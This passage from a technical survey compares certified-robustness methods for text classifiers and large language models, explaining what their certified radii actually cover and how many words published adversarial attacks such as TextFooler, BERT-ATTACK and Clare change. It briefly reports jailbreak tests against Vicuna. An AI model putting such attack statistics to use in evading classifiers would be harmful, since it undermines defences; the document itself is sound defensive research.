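Shuffling does not solve the problem for insertions, because the attacker can choose any word. In the worst case, certifying against r inserted words requires a Euclidean radius of √r times the largest distance between any two word embeddings. Huang and colleagues report that the radii in Text-CRS are smaller than that largest distance, so the certificate cannot cover even one arbitrary insertion.

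### Certified accuracy without a stated radius

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 90.2% across their three collections, two models and four types of attack, using the best noise level for each combination. Ordinary training gives 91.2% accuracy. They omit the radius at which a text counts as certified from their main table. In the printed algorithm, the certifier returns a radius whenever the lower bound on the top score exceeds 50%, so any radius above zero seems to count.

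Some of the results fit this reading. For reordering on AG News, BERT's certified accuracy at the lowest noise level is 95.6%, higher than its 93.6% accuracy on unattacked texts. Certified accuracy could not be the higher of the two if both were measured on the same texts. The first figure comes from 500 texts and the second from the full test set, which can explain the difference, but with a demanding radius certified accuracy would normally be clearly lower. Separate graphs in the paper show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows, then dropping abruptly to zero.

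A radius just above zero may cover no altered text. With 50 synonyms per word, a score below about 55% gives a synonym radius of less than 1, which is too small to cover replacing even one word with its closest synonym. For the LSTM at the lowest noise level, an insertion radius of 0.2 requires a score of about 98%, and most words have no neighbour within that distance.

The other main evidence for Text-CRS comes from tests on five published attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on undefended models and kept only the altered texts that fooled the models. They certified 500 of these texts for each combination of attack, dataset and model. The table shows the average certified accuracy, first for the version of Text-CRS designed for the attack and then for the insertion version.

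| Attack | What it does | Matching version | Insertion version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaces words with synonyms | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| WordReorder | Reorders neighbouring words | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| SynonymInsert | Inserts synonyms of words in the text | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| BAE-Insert | Inserts words predicted by BERT | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| InputReduction | Removes the least important words | 77.1% | 69.9% |

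In these results, the smoothed classifiers recovered the correct label for most texts that fool an ordinary model. SAFER correctly labelled 66.8% to 80.0% of the texts from the last four attacks, although its certificate does not apply to them. But a certificate would have ruled out an attack in advance only if the altered text was within the certified radius of the original. The percentages in this table do not establish that, because the certifier started from the altered texts rather than the originals. The attacks also did not search for weaknesses in the smoothed classifiers.

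### Other vector distances and the words inside them

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* introduces CISS, a method that measures distance after a small network, the encoder, has converted the text into a vector. CISS uses interval bounds to calculate the farthest an attack could move the vector by substituting any combination of listed synonyms. It certifies the text only if the radius is at least that large.

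The region around a certified text therefore contains every version that the synonym table permits, with no limit on the number of changed words. With Jia and colleagues' table, CISS certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, while SAFER certified 69.20% and 80.63%.

We can learn something about words from these percentages, but not from the radius behind them. Raising the noise strength σ from 0.5 to 4 made the radius for any given score eight times as large, but certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% because training adapts the encoder to the noise.

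Text-RS adds noise directly to the word embeddings. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, observed that the distances between GloVe vectors of synonyms cluster around similar values, and they used these distances to set the noise level σ. For each word, σ starts out as the distance to the farthest of its k closest synonyms, with k = 5 in the experiments. At that noise level, a top score of about 84% and a runner-up score of about 16% give a radius just large enough to cover all k synonyms. The required radius grows with the square root of the number of words the attacker changes, so four changed words need a top score of about 97.7%, and nine need about 99.9%.

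During training, however, Text-RS can reduce the noise below that starting level, so the radius may no longer reach the synonyms. The proof also keeps the noise fixed when a word changes, even though the new word has its own synonyms and therefore its own noise level. The experiments do not show how often the guarantee holds, because they report accuracy under attack instead of radii or certified accuracy. On IMDB, a CNN trained with Text-RS kept 80.6% to 85.1% accuracy under five attacks. BERT kept only 37.8% to 40.5% under three attacks that use language models to find replacements.

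La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measure the robustness of an ordinary classifier without smoothing it. The maximal safe radius is the distance in embedding space from a text to the nearest point where the label changes. Computing it exactly is impractical, so they calculate a lower bound, which is the guarantee. They obtain an upper bound by searching for real word substitutions that change the label.

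The nearest point in embedding space where the label changes need not correspond to any word, so a text could keep its label under every real substitution and still have a tiny maximal safe radius. If the lower bound on that radius is smaller than the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour, the guarantee covers only the original text. Translating the bound into words requires listing the words within that distance of each word in the text, and these lists will differ.

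## Counting words after a language model has filtered or rewritten the text

A certified radius can count edited words in a text that a language model has already altered, rather than in the user's original. In *CluCERT* (December 2025), a language model first discards the less important words of a text, and the certified radius applies to the words that remain. The method certifies large language models used as classifiers. It needs only their answers, so it also works with commercial models such as ChatGPT-3.5.

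### From fifteen words to eleven

The paper's example is a fifteen-word sentence about an airline whose response to delayed flights "was thoughtful and showed genuine concern for passengers". CluCERT processes it in five steps:

1. A language model sorts the words into four levels of importance. It answers several differently phrased prompts, and the program combines the answers and keeps the L highest-ranked words in their original order. This leaves eleven words: "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers."
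2. The program chooses random positions to keep and replaces the words at all other positions with synonyms, mainly from the dictionary database WordNet. "Flights" may become "travel" and "concern" may become "care". The experiments use 1,000 such copies per text.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and discards all but the largest cluster.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.
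5. The program looks for the largest number of edited words, d, that satisfies the bound.

The bound requires

top score − runner-up's score > 2γΔ

where Δ is the same quantity as in RanMASK, the share of copies that keep at least one edited word. The new factor γ stands for the chance that such a copy changes its label. Suppose each copy keeps three of the eleven words, the scores are 90% and 5%, and γ is 0.9. One edited word is among the three in 27% of the copies, which requires a gap of 49 points. For two edited words, Δ is 49% and the required gap is 88 points. The actual gap is 85 points, so the radius is one.

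*CluCERT* sets γ to the top score. With two labels, this gives the same condition as RanMASK's shortcut for β, so it can certify texts whose labels an attacker can change. The paper's own definition gives a stricter value because it takes the worst case over all texts, edits and choices of kept words. If a single permitted edit changes the label of a single copy, γ is 1.

The table shows the average certified radius in words, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier and 2,000 texts from each collection. GSM8K consists of math word problems, where the "label" is the final number.

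| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clusters | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

All four rows count words in the filtered text, because the experiment applied the same filter before every method. The radii vary widely within each collection. On SST2, their standard deviation is as large as their average. *CluCERT* plots certified accuracy for each number of words but does not list the values. Accuracy on unattacked texts, measured with the smaller model Vicuna, was 91.0% on SST2 and 84.3% on AG News.

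### One edit can become four

Suppose the filter reduces the twelve-word review, "The film was slow at first but the ending was truly wonderful", to its five most important words. These edits each change one word of the review:

| Edit to the review | Filtered text | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | film slow ending truly wonderful | 0 |
| "but" becomes "yet" | film slow ending truly wonderful | 0 |
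| "film" becomes "movie" | movie slow ending truly wonderful | 1 |
| "The" becomes "Dull" | Dull film slow ending wonderful | 4 |

In the last row, "Dull" enters the filtered text and pushes out "truly", so the three words between them move one place to the right. A radius of three in the filtered text does not cover this single edit, but it covers any number of edits that leave the filtered text unchanged. A radius of d words can therefore protect against more or fewer than d edits to the review, depending on how the filter handles them.

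The proof in *CluCERT* compares two texts of equal length that differ in at most d positions, and does not cover the filtering step. The paper presents this as an advantage because the guarantee then concerns the text's core meaning. But an attacker edits the text before the filter runs, so the radius would give a guarantee for the user's text only if someone proved a limit on how many filtered words one edit can change. If that limit were four, a radius of three would not cover even one edit, and a radius of eight would cover two.

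No such limit is obvious for a language model, which judges each word in context. One edit could change the ranking of words the attacker never touched. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked two standard methods for scoring word importance. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the old and new scores by over 20% without changing the classifier's label. Those methods calculate importance from a classifier's behaviour, so the size of the effect may be different when a language model ranks the words.

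A language model's rankings can also change without any edit to the text. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured how often features changed places when a model ranked them repeatedly, and found that rankings were more stable when the prompt fixed the features' names. *CluCERT* acknowledges that its filter can drop informative words and that prompt wording can add variance. If two runs on the same review keep different words, the radius from the first run applies to a text that the second run never classifies.

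The filter does seem to help against ordinary attacks. It lowered the success rate of two published attacks, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on AG News and by 2.1 to 4.2 points on SST2. These results do not guarantee protection against an attacker who sets out to exploit the filter.

A simpler filter, which gave each word a fixed importance score regardless of its neighbours, could preserve the guarantee. Replacing r words of the review could then change at most r of the words the filter keeps. The other kept words would stay in the same order, though their positions might shift. The guarantee from random deletion, as in CERT-ED, depends only on the words two texts share in order, so a radius of r replacements in the filtered text would also hold for the original. But the filter would be cruder, because it would have to score "slow" the same in a film review and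 a cookery book.

### Why rewriting each copy is safe

Self-denoising also lets a language model change the text, but only after random masking. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) mask random words of the original text and ask the model Alpaca to fill the gaps so that each sentence reads naturally. Alpaca then classifies the completed copies. At masking rates of 70% or more, too little text remains for good guesses, so the program removes the placeholders instead.

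Suppose an attacker replaces "film" with "carpet" in the review. As with ordinary masking, the copies that hide that position are the same as before the attack, so Alpaca completes and labels them the same way. If "carpet" is visible, Alpaca may fill the gaps around it absurdly, but the bound already counts every such copy as lost. The guarantee therefore holds for the original text, and d is counted in words the user typed.

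The idea comes from image classification. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) placed a program that removes noise in front of an existing classifier and treated the two as a new base classifier. Smoothing works with any base classifier, so the same proof applies. The program only has to remove the random noise that the defence adds, not the attacker's changes. For a standard classifier of ImageNet photographs, the method raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33% without retraining the classifier.

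A filter that runs first has no such protection, since the attacker's word reaches it every time. Relative to the original text, it acts like a mask that always hides certain words, and the attacker can influence which ones. Image researchers met a similar problem when they adjusted the noise strength to each image. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed that earlier methods of this kind had no valid guarantee. Their remedy works only under strict limits on how quickly the noise strength may change from one image to the next.

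Two later steps in CluCERT fail the same test. The proof assumes that the original and attacked texts give identical copies whenever the program replaces the edited word. This assumption fails because the program looks up the word it is replacing in WordNet to find a synonym. It turns "flights" into "travel", but if an attacker has changed "flights" to "carpets", it might produce "rugs". The copies then differ whether or not the program keeps the edited word. CluCERT's bound does not allow for such differences, although SAFER's does. The assumption would hold if a model guessed the missing word from its surroundings, as in self-denoising.

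Clustering is a problem because the program compares all the copies before it discards any. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 copies form one cluster, all labelled "positive", and 480 form another, all labelled "negative". The program keeps the larger cluster, so "positive" scores 100%. An attacker then edits one word, which moves 30 copies to the second cluster and changes their label to "negative". The second cluster now has 510 copies, so "negative" scores 100%. Under the bound, an edit that affects 3% of the copies should move a score by at most three points. *CluCERT* proves that clustering enlarges the radius, but the proof assumes that clustering raises the leading label's score, and it does not account for which cluster is largest after an attack.

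### What self-denoising certifies

Zhang and colleagues state the radius for self-denoising as a percentage of the words in the original text, and let the attacker replace that share of the words with anything. At a radius of 5%, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These must be relative gains, because the experiment used 100 texts from each collection, so any difference in percentage points would be a whole number.

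In a short text, a small percentage may not amount to a whole word. At 5%, an attacker may replace two words of a 43-word news item but none in a 19-word sentence. Zhang and colleagues picked the best masking rate separately for each percentage. For SST2 at 1% to 4%, the best masking rate was 10% for RanMASK and 20% to 30% for self-denoising. The bound cannot certify even one replacement at masking rates this low, which confirms that some of the results cover no edits.

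The certified accuracies at 1% and 10% come from classifiers with different masking rates. The reported accuracy on unattacked texts, 90.0% on SST2 and 84.0% on AG News, comes from classifiers that mask only 5% of the words, so these figures do not all describe one system. The certification step follows RanMASK's published procedure, and that procedure's shortcut and counting error may have inflated these results too.

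In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept the same certificate and also tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Against an attack that adapted to the defence, Vicuna recognized and refused 68% of the harmful requests with self-denoising at a masking rate of 30%, compared with 28% without a defence. The jailbreak tests measured robustness only to particular attacks and did not give a certified radius.

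### Certificates for random changes

A certificate can also be given without assuming an attacker. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify models against random changes that a human reader would ignore. Some change the format of a prompt, such as "Sentence 1:" becoming "Sentence [I]-". Others add typos, invisible characters or markup to the text. The experiments do not include synonyms or paraphrases.

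For a certified prompt, the model is guaranteed to give the correct label on at least 90% of the randomly changed versions. The margin measures how far the correct label is ahead of its rivals. Random changes shift the margin, often in the same direction, and the prompt passes if its margin exceeds the average loss plus an allowance for variation. One version of the certificate uses Chebyshev's inequality to set this allowance at about 3.2 standard deviations, because at most 10% of outcomes can lie farther than that from the average. If random changes lower the margin by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a margin of 1.35 is enough.

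Zhou and colleagues also correct the model's outputs for the average shift, which they call debiasing. The table gives the average share of prompts certified with Chebyshev's inequality, before and after this correction:

| Model | Format changes: before | Format changes: after | Text changes: before | Text changes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
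| Qwen 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The certificates hold only if the kind of random change stays the same. Zhou and colleagues estimated the range of the shifts from half of the changed prompts and checked the result on the other half. In that second half, the models correctly labelled nearly all versions of the certified prompts. A service whose users make other kinds of typos would need new estimates.

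These percentages do not translate into a number of edited words. If a prompt has 200 equally likely variants, a 90% guarantee allows the model to fail on 20 of them, and an attacker needs only one. A certified radius of one word allows no failures among the texts it covers, however unlikely a text is. Zhou and colleagues use the term "robustness radius" differently, for how far random changes may move one of the model's output numbers. A smaller value is better there because it means the output is more stable.

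## Why the numbers cannot be ranked against each other

The certified results for SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED cannot be ranked against each other because they count different edits. SAFER can certify a 231-word film review against changes to every word. On AG News, the median certified radius is four words for RanMASK at a 90% masking rate and three edits for CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate.

The table below shows which of four certificates cover each change to the twelve-word review "The film was slow at first but the ending was truly wonderful". It assumes that SAFER's synonym table includes the synonyms used in the first two rows below and that LipsLev's collection contains the digit 0.

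| Edit to the review | SAFER, all words | RanMASK, 2 words | CERT-ED, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" becomes "movie" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "film", "slow", "ending" and "wonderful" all become listed synonyms | Yes | No | No | No |
| "film" becomes "carpet" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "wonderful" becomes "w0nderful" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "wonderful" becomes "won derful" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
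| "The film" becomes "The whole film" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "truly wonderful" becomes "wonderful" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "was truly" becomes "truly was" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It starts slowly yet it finishes beautifully" | No | No | No | No |

Self-denoising states its radius as a percentage of the words, so a 10% certificate would allow one arbitrary replacement in this review. Text-CRS and CluCERT have no column because the words alone do not determine the answer. For Text-CRS it also depends on the words' embeddings and positions, and for CluCERT on which words the filter keeps.

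### When one region contains another

One certificate gives a stronger guarantee for a text than another if its certified region contains the other's entire region and more. Only SAFER's region includes the review with four synonyms, and only RanMASK's includes the review about a carpet, so neither guarantee is stronger.

A large enough RanMASK radius would contain SAFER's region. If only four words in the twelve-word review have listed synonyms, a radius of four is enough. If all twelve do, the radius has to be twelve, and the smoothed classifier would have to give every twelve-word text the same label. A long review may have a hundred words with synonyms, but RanMASK cannot certify a radius above six at a masking rate of 90%.

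The relationship is simpler if both certificates limit the number of words changed. Ye and colleagues' theorem also works for a limit of, say, two synonym substitutions. A RanMASK radius of two contains that region because it allows any word as a replacement, including synonyms.

At the same radius, an edit-distance certificate covers every text that a RanMASK certificate covers, because each replacement is one edit. A radius of three edits covers any mixture of up to three insertions, deletions and replacements, while a RanMASK radius of three covers only replacements. Huang and colleagues point out in *AdaptDel* that a graph of certified accuracy against radius therefore understates what the edit-distance methods guarantee when RanMASK appears on the same axis.

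When RanMASK has the larger radius, as it does in the AG News medians, neither region contains the other. Four replaced words are outside a region of three edits, but that region includes texts with one inserted word, which RanMASK's region of four replacements does not.

### Counting the texts in the region

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues propose certified cardinality as a common measure. It is the number of distinct texts in the certified region, and it plays the role that volume plays in comparisons of certificates for images. For a text of n words, a vocabulary of V words and a radius of r replacements, the count is

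1 + n(V − 1) + C(n, 2)(V − 1)² + … + C(n, r)(V − 1)^r

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r words out of n. Each term counts the texts with exactly that many replaced words. The results are so large that papers report only the power of ten.

The reported value for RanMASK on AG News, at a masking rate of 80%, is easy to check by hand. An average item has 38 words, the median radius is two, and the assumed vocabulary has 50,265 words:

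- There are 703 ways to choose two of the 38 words.
- Each pair has 50,264 × 50,264 possible replacements, or about 2.5 billion.
- The product is about 1.78 trillion. Texts with one replaced word add only 1.9 million.

This is 10 to the power 12.25, exactly the published median.

The texts within a given edit distance are harder to count because different edits can produce the same text. Huang and colleagues use a lower bound, based on a theorem that a text repeating a single word has the fewest neighbours. They estimate that this bound is about a tenth of the true count. For 38 words and a radius of two, the bound is about 5.6 trillion texts, roughly three times RanMASK's count.

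The table gives the main comparison between the two methods, with the median number of texts as a power of ten:

| Collection | Masking or deletion rate | RanMASK: radius | CERT-ED: radius | RanMASK: power of ten | CERT-ED: power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 2 | 2 | 12.25 | 12.65 |
| IMDB | 90% | 2 | 2 | 14.02 | 14.49 |
| Spam-assassin | 90% | 6 | 6 | 37.49 | 38.66 |
| LUN | 90% | 6 | 6 | 34.51 | 37.94 |
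| SatNews | 95% | 7 | 8 | 47.09 | 54.76 |

CERT-ED has the higher count in every row, and higher accuracy on unattacked texts in every row except AG News. But at a rate of 90% on AG News, RanMASK has the higher count, 22.91 to 18.65, because its median radius is four instead of three.

Equal radii normally give counts that differ only slightly. At a radius of six in a text of a few hundred words, counting insertions and deletions as well makes the region about seven times as large, which raises the exponent of ten by 0.9. On LUN the exponents differ by 3.4 because the two medians come from different articles. By the formula, an exponent of 34.51 corresponds to five replaced words in an article of about 415 words, and 37.94 to six edits in one of about 90 words. A very short article with a radius of six can have fewer neighbours than a long one with a radius of five, so the median cardinality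 can come from a text whose radius is below the median radius.

### Orders of magnitude in edited words

In a 200-word text, increasing the radius from two edits to three multiplies the count by 66 × 50,264, or about 3.3 million. Increasing it from ten to eleven multiplies the count by about 870,000. One more edit therefore multiplies the count by roughly a million, or six orders of magnitude.

On SatNews, Huang and colleagues find that CERT-ED certifies a set up to 10^10 times larger than RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy. For an average SatNews article, which has 385 words, raising the radius from seven edits to eight enlarges the set by 6.4 orders of magnitude. Even if the full factor of 10^10 came from a larger radius, that radius would be larger by about one and a half edits.

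The abstract of *AdaptDel* reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median, which should be about five edits. The appendix confirms this and identifies the source of the gain:

| Method | Spam-assassin: power of ten | LUN: power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | 38.66 | 37.68 |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% deleted | 38.79 | 38.90 |
| AdaptDel+ | 72.74 | 66.90 |

The formula for edit distance converts these values back into edits. On spam, 38.66 corresponds to six edits, and 72.74 corresponds to eleven in a message of about 320 words or twelve in one of about 100. On LUN, 66.90 corresponds to ten edits in an article of about 350 words or eleven in one of about 95. The gain is four to six edits. Almost all of it comes from AdaptDel+, the version that chooses its deletion rates by searching on training texts. Ordinary AdaptDel gains about one order of magnitude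 on LUN and almost nothing on spam. On IMDB, AdaptDel+ scores slightly lower than CERT-ED, at 14.01 compared with 14.49.

The choice of baseline also matters. With 95% of the words deleted, CERT-ED already reaches 67.04 on spam and 61.44 on LUN. AdaptDel+ exceeds those results by 5.7 and 5.5 orders of magnitude, which amounts to about one edit, and is about one percentage point less accurate on unattacked texts.

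### Where the count misleads

Certified cardinality works reasonably well for comparing RanMASK and CERT-ED, because both allow any word and Huang and colleagues use the same vocabulary for each. It does not work when the certified regions contain different kinds of text.

If each word in a hundred-word text has five listed synonyms, every position has six possible words, so a certificate that lets all of them change covers 6^100 texts, or about 10^78. A region that allows any word as a replacement is larger than this only from a radius of 14. A 38-word news item with five synonyms per word has about 10^29.6 permitted versions, whereas RanMASK's highest median on AG News is 10^23.7. The synonym certificate covers far more texts by this count, but none of them contains a replacement from outside the synonym table.

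The any-word count is also inflated by nonsense texts, which make up almost all of the region. Suppose 50 words would fit naturally at each position of the 38-word item. Then only about 1.76 million of the 1.78 trillion texts with two replaced words would read naturally, or one in a million. The others still matter because an attacker may use misspellings or odd words, but the count weights a text with two random words the same as one an attacker would plausibly send.

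The size of the vocabulary is an assumption as well. Huang and colleagues take 50,265 from RoBERTa's list of tokens, many of which are fragments of words, and note that the number really belongs to the description of the attacker. Their certificate counts words separated by spaces, and any string of characters can be such a word. These are the counts for two replacements in a 38-word text:

| Assumed vocabulary | Texts in the region |
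|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 10^10.8 |
| 50,265 words | 10^12.2 |
| 1,000,000 words | 10^14.8 |

Changing the vocabulary size can reverse a ranking. With four replaced words, the any-word region for the 38-word item becomes larger than the synonym region once the vocabulary exceeds about 1.5 million words. A vocabulary that large is reasonable if misspellings count, since there are almost 12 million five-letter strings alone.

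Counting the texts a certificate covers also undervalues protection against deletions. Removing one word can produce at most as many texts as there are words to remove, whereas replacing one produces 50,264 times as many. In a 200-word text, a certificate against any three removed words covers about 1.3 million texts, and a certificate against one replaced word covers 10 million. Yet the second certificate doesn't protect against an attacker who deletes "not". The measure gives little weight to insertions too. Extending a radius of two from replacements alone to replacements, deletions and insertions raises the count by half an order of magnitude, while allowing one more replacement raises it by about six orders.

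### Converting one radius into another

Certificates can be compared more fairly by fixing the kind of edit and counting how many such edits each one guarantees will not change the classifier's prediction. The next table gives these counts for a radius of six. Each count holds whichever words or characters the attacker chooses, provided the attacker makes no other kind of edit.

| The attacker's edits | CERT-ED, 6 edits | RanMASK, 6 words | SAFER, all words | LipsLev, 6 characters |
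|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed synonyms | 6 | 6 | All | 0 |
| Arbitrary replacements | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Added words | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed words | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps of neighbouring words | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited characters, including spaces | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A radius of six word edits covers only three word swaps or three character edits, because a swap or a stray space takes two word edits. A radius in characters does not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary word replacement, because a word can have any number of letters.

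Huang and colleagues use this kind of conversion when they assign Text-CRS a radius of zero edits. A zero in the table means that the certificate does not cover every edit of that kind, though it may cover some. For instance, LipsLev's six-character radius covers changing "film" to "movie" but not "wonderful" to "marvellous".

### Equal accuracy as well as equal edits

Because hiding or deleting more words usually raises the radius and lowers accuracy, comparing radii is fair only if the classifiers are about equally accurate on unattacked texts. The spam results in *CERT-ED* show how much this matters:

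| Masking or deletion rate | RanMASK: radius | RanMASK: accuracy | CERT-ED: radius | CERT-ED: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 97.9% | 3 | 97.8% |
| 90% | 6 | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% |
| 95% | 11 | 96.1% | 10 | 97.8% |

If the attacker can only replace words, both radii count the same thing, and RanMASK has the highest one in the table. But if the spam filter must be at least 97% accurate, RanMASK has to use a rate of 90%, which gives a radius of six words, while CERT-ED can keep its radius of ten. A rate between 90% and 95% might narrow the gap, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

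On AG News the order is different. With a minimum accuracy of 91%, RanMASK certifies four replaced words and CERT-ED certifies three. If the attacker can also insert words, RanMASK certifies none.

Results from two synonym certificates can be compared only if both use the same table of permitted replacements. Ye and colleagues used the same table to compare SAFER with interval bounds, and SAFER's certified accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher on IMDB and 10.9 points higher on Amazon. Chance could explain the IMDB lead, because with 1,250 reviews each certified accuracy has a margin of error of about two points. With 6,500 Amazon reviews, the margin is only about one point, much smaller than the lead.

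### Testing on the same attacked texts

Attacking two defences gives a comparison that does not depend on how their certificates count edits, but the same attack program may not test them equally. Huang and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED processes queries about three times as fast as RanMASK, so attackers could try more changes against it. On AG News, the attack Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED, which kept 67.9% accuracy, and 4,253 to RanMASK, which kept 77.3%.

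When Huang and colleagues instead gave both defences the texts that had already fooled an unprotected classifier, the difference almost disappeared. CERT-ED labelled 90.3% of the Clare texts correctly and RanMASK 90.4%. This test is fairer but weaker, because the attacks never targeted the smoothed classifiers. On SatNews, the direct test with Clare was uninformative because every attack on the two smoothed classifiers ran out of time, which Huang and colleagues counted as a successful defence.

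The way a defence combines its random copies can also reverse the result. Zeng and colleagues attacked SAFER and RanMASK with TextFooler on AG News, using BERT as the base classifier:

| Combination of the copies | SAFER: accuracy under attack | RanMASK, 90% masked: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 78.6% | 51.9% |
| Averaged outputs | 26.1% | 47.3% |

They consider the comparison unfair, because voting hampers the attack's search, especially against SAFER, and because SAFER uses the same synonym table as TextFooler.

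A larger certified radius does not necessarily mean more resistance to attacks such as TextFooler. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues attacked 200 texts from each of three collections and found AdaptDel broadly comparable to CERT-ED, even though AdaptDel had larger certified radii. Under TextFooler on IMDB, AdaptDel kept 48.5% accuracy and CERT-ED kept 53.0%. They explain that AdaptDel adjusts its deletion rate for the worst case covered by the proof, while these attacks are not designed to find that case.

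The ranking also depends on the attack. The same tests included FreeLB, which trains a classifier on slightly altered embeddings and provides no certificate. On IMDB, it did best against BAE-I, an attack that inserts words, with 73.0% accuracy compared with 66.0% for AdaptDel. Under BERT-ATTACK, its accuracy was only 6.0%, compared with 57.5% for AdaptDel.

### Other settings that have to match

Even two radii in the same unit can differ because of the way researchers measured them. The published experiments used these settings:

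| Setting | SAFER | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Random copies for the estimate | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Base model | CNN, Char-CNN or BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Test texts per collection | 1,250 or 6,500 | 1,000 | 2,378 to 25,000 |

The number of copies matters most for texts close to a threshold. Suppose a two-label classifier labels an email "spam" in 97.2% of its copies at a deletion rate of 90%. With 4,000 copies and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error reduces the certified radius to five. For the same classifier and email, 100,000 copies give a radius of six, even at a stricter confidence level of 99.9%.

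The choice of base model can affect certified accuracy more than the choice of certification method. On IMDB, switching SAFER from a CNN to Char-CNN, which reads single characters, added 0.9 points of certified accuracy. Switching to BERT added 6.2 points, about four times SAFER's lead over interval bounds. A paper that compared its method on BERT with an older method on a CNN would mostly measure the difference between the models.

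The rule for splitting a text into words also has to match, because it changes the word count. The same AG News item might count as 43 words under one rule and 38 under another. At a masking rate of 90%, four words would be visible either way. The share of copies that show at least one of five replaced words would then be 40% under the first rule and 45% under the second, so certifying the same radius would require a higher score under the second.

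## How many words real attacks change

At settings that keep the classifier accurate, certificates that let an attacker use any word have a median radius of two or three words on IMDB film reviews, three or four on AG News items and up to 11 on spam emails. Papers on attacks usually report the share of a text's words that an attack changed. Multiplying that share by the average text length gives a rough count to compare with these radii.

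### From three words to a hundred

All the attacks in this table targeted BERT, a 2018 model, so the counts may differ for newer classifiers. MR is a collection of single-sentence film reviews, and the fake news articles come from a public competition.

| Collection | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | Clare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 16.7%, about 3 words | – | – |
| AG News | 43 to 46 | 22.0%, about 9 words | 15.4%, about 7 words | 6.1%, about 3 words |
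| Yelp | 152 to 157 | 13.9%, about 21 words | 4.1%, about 6 words | 10.3%, at most 10 words |
| IMDB | 215 | 6.1%, about 13 words | 4.4%, about 9 words | – |
| Fake news | 885 | 11.7%, about 104 words | 1.1%, about 10 words | – |

Jin and colleagues measured TextFooler, and Li and colleagues measured BERT-ATTACK. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Clare, which inserts a placeholder into the text and fills it using a language model. The placeholder can replace one word, add a new word between two others, or merge two neighbouring words into one. Clare's tests used only texts of up to 100 words, which explains the upper limit for Yelp.

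On AG News, the average TextFooler attack changes more than eight words, over twice RanMASK's median radius of four. The average Clare attack just fits within CERT-ED's median radius of three edits. On IMDB, both replacement attacks far exceed a radius of two.

The counts depend heavily on the attack's setup. In the Clare paper, BERT-ATTACK changed 7.9% of the words in AG News items, about half the share reported in the BERT-ATTACK paper, and it succeeded on 63% of the items instead of about 89%. The Clare paper averages over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult texts appears to change fewer words.

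Attackers can change fewer words when they don't have to preserve the text's meaning. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's check on sentence meaning, the share of changed words on IMDB fell from 6.1% to 4.0%, or from about 13 words to nine.

Attacks also have to change more words to fool a better-defended classifier. After Li and colleagues added Clare's altered texts to BERT's training data, Clare had to change about 11% of the words in an AG News item instead of 6%, or five words instead of three. The table covers ordinary classifiers, and a smoothed one may well take more words to fool.

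Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) varied the number of edits their attack, BAE, could make. On TREC, a collection of short questions sorted by type, classifiers stayed fairly accurate when the attack could change no more than 20% of the words. The loss of accuracy levelled off at 40% to 50%, which is only three or four words per question.

BAE and Clare can both insert words, and a certified radius for replacements does not cover insertions. On MR, BERT misclassified 24.3% of the test sentences only when BAE could insert words as well as replace them. On AG News, Clare succeeded on 68.1% of items with insertions alone and on 66.7% with replacements alone. An attacker facing a certificate for replacements can therefore switch to insertions and succeed about as often.

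### Attacks that need a single word

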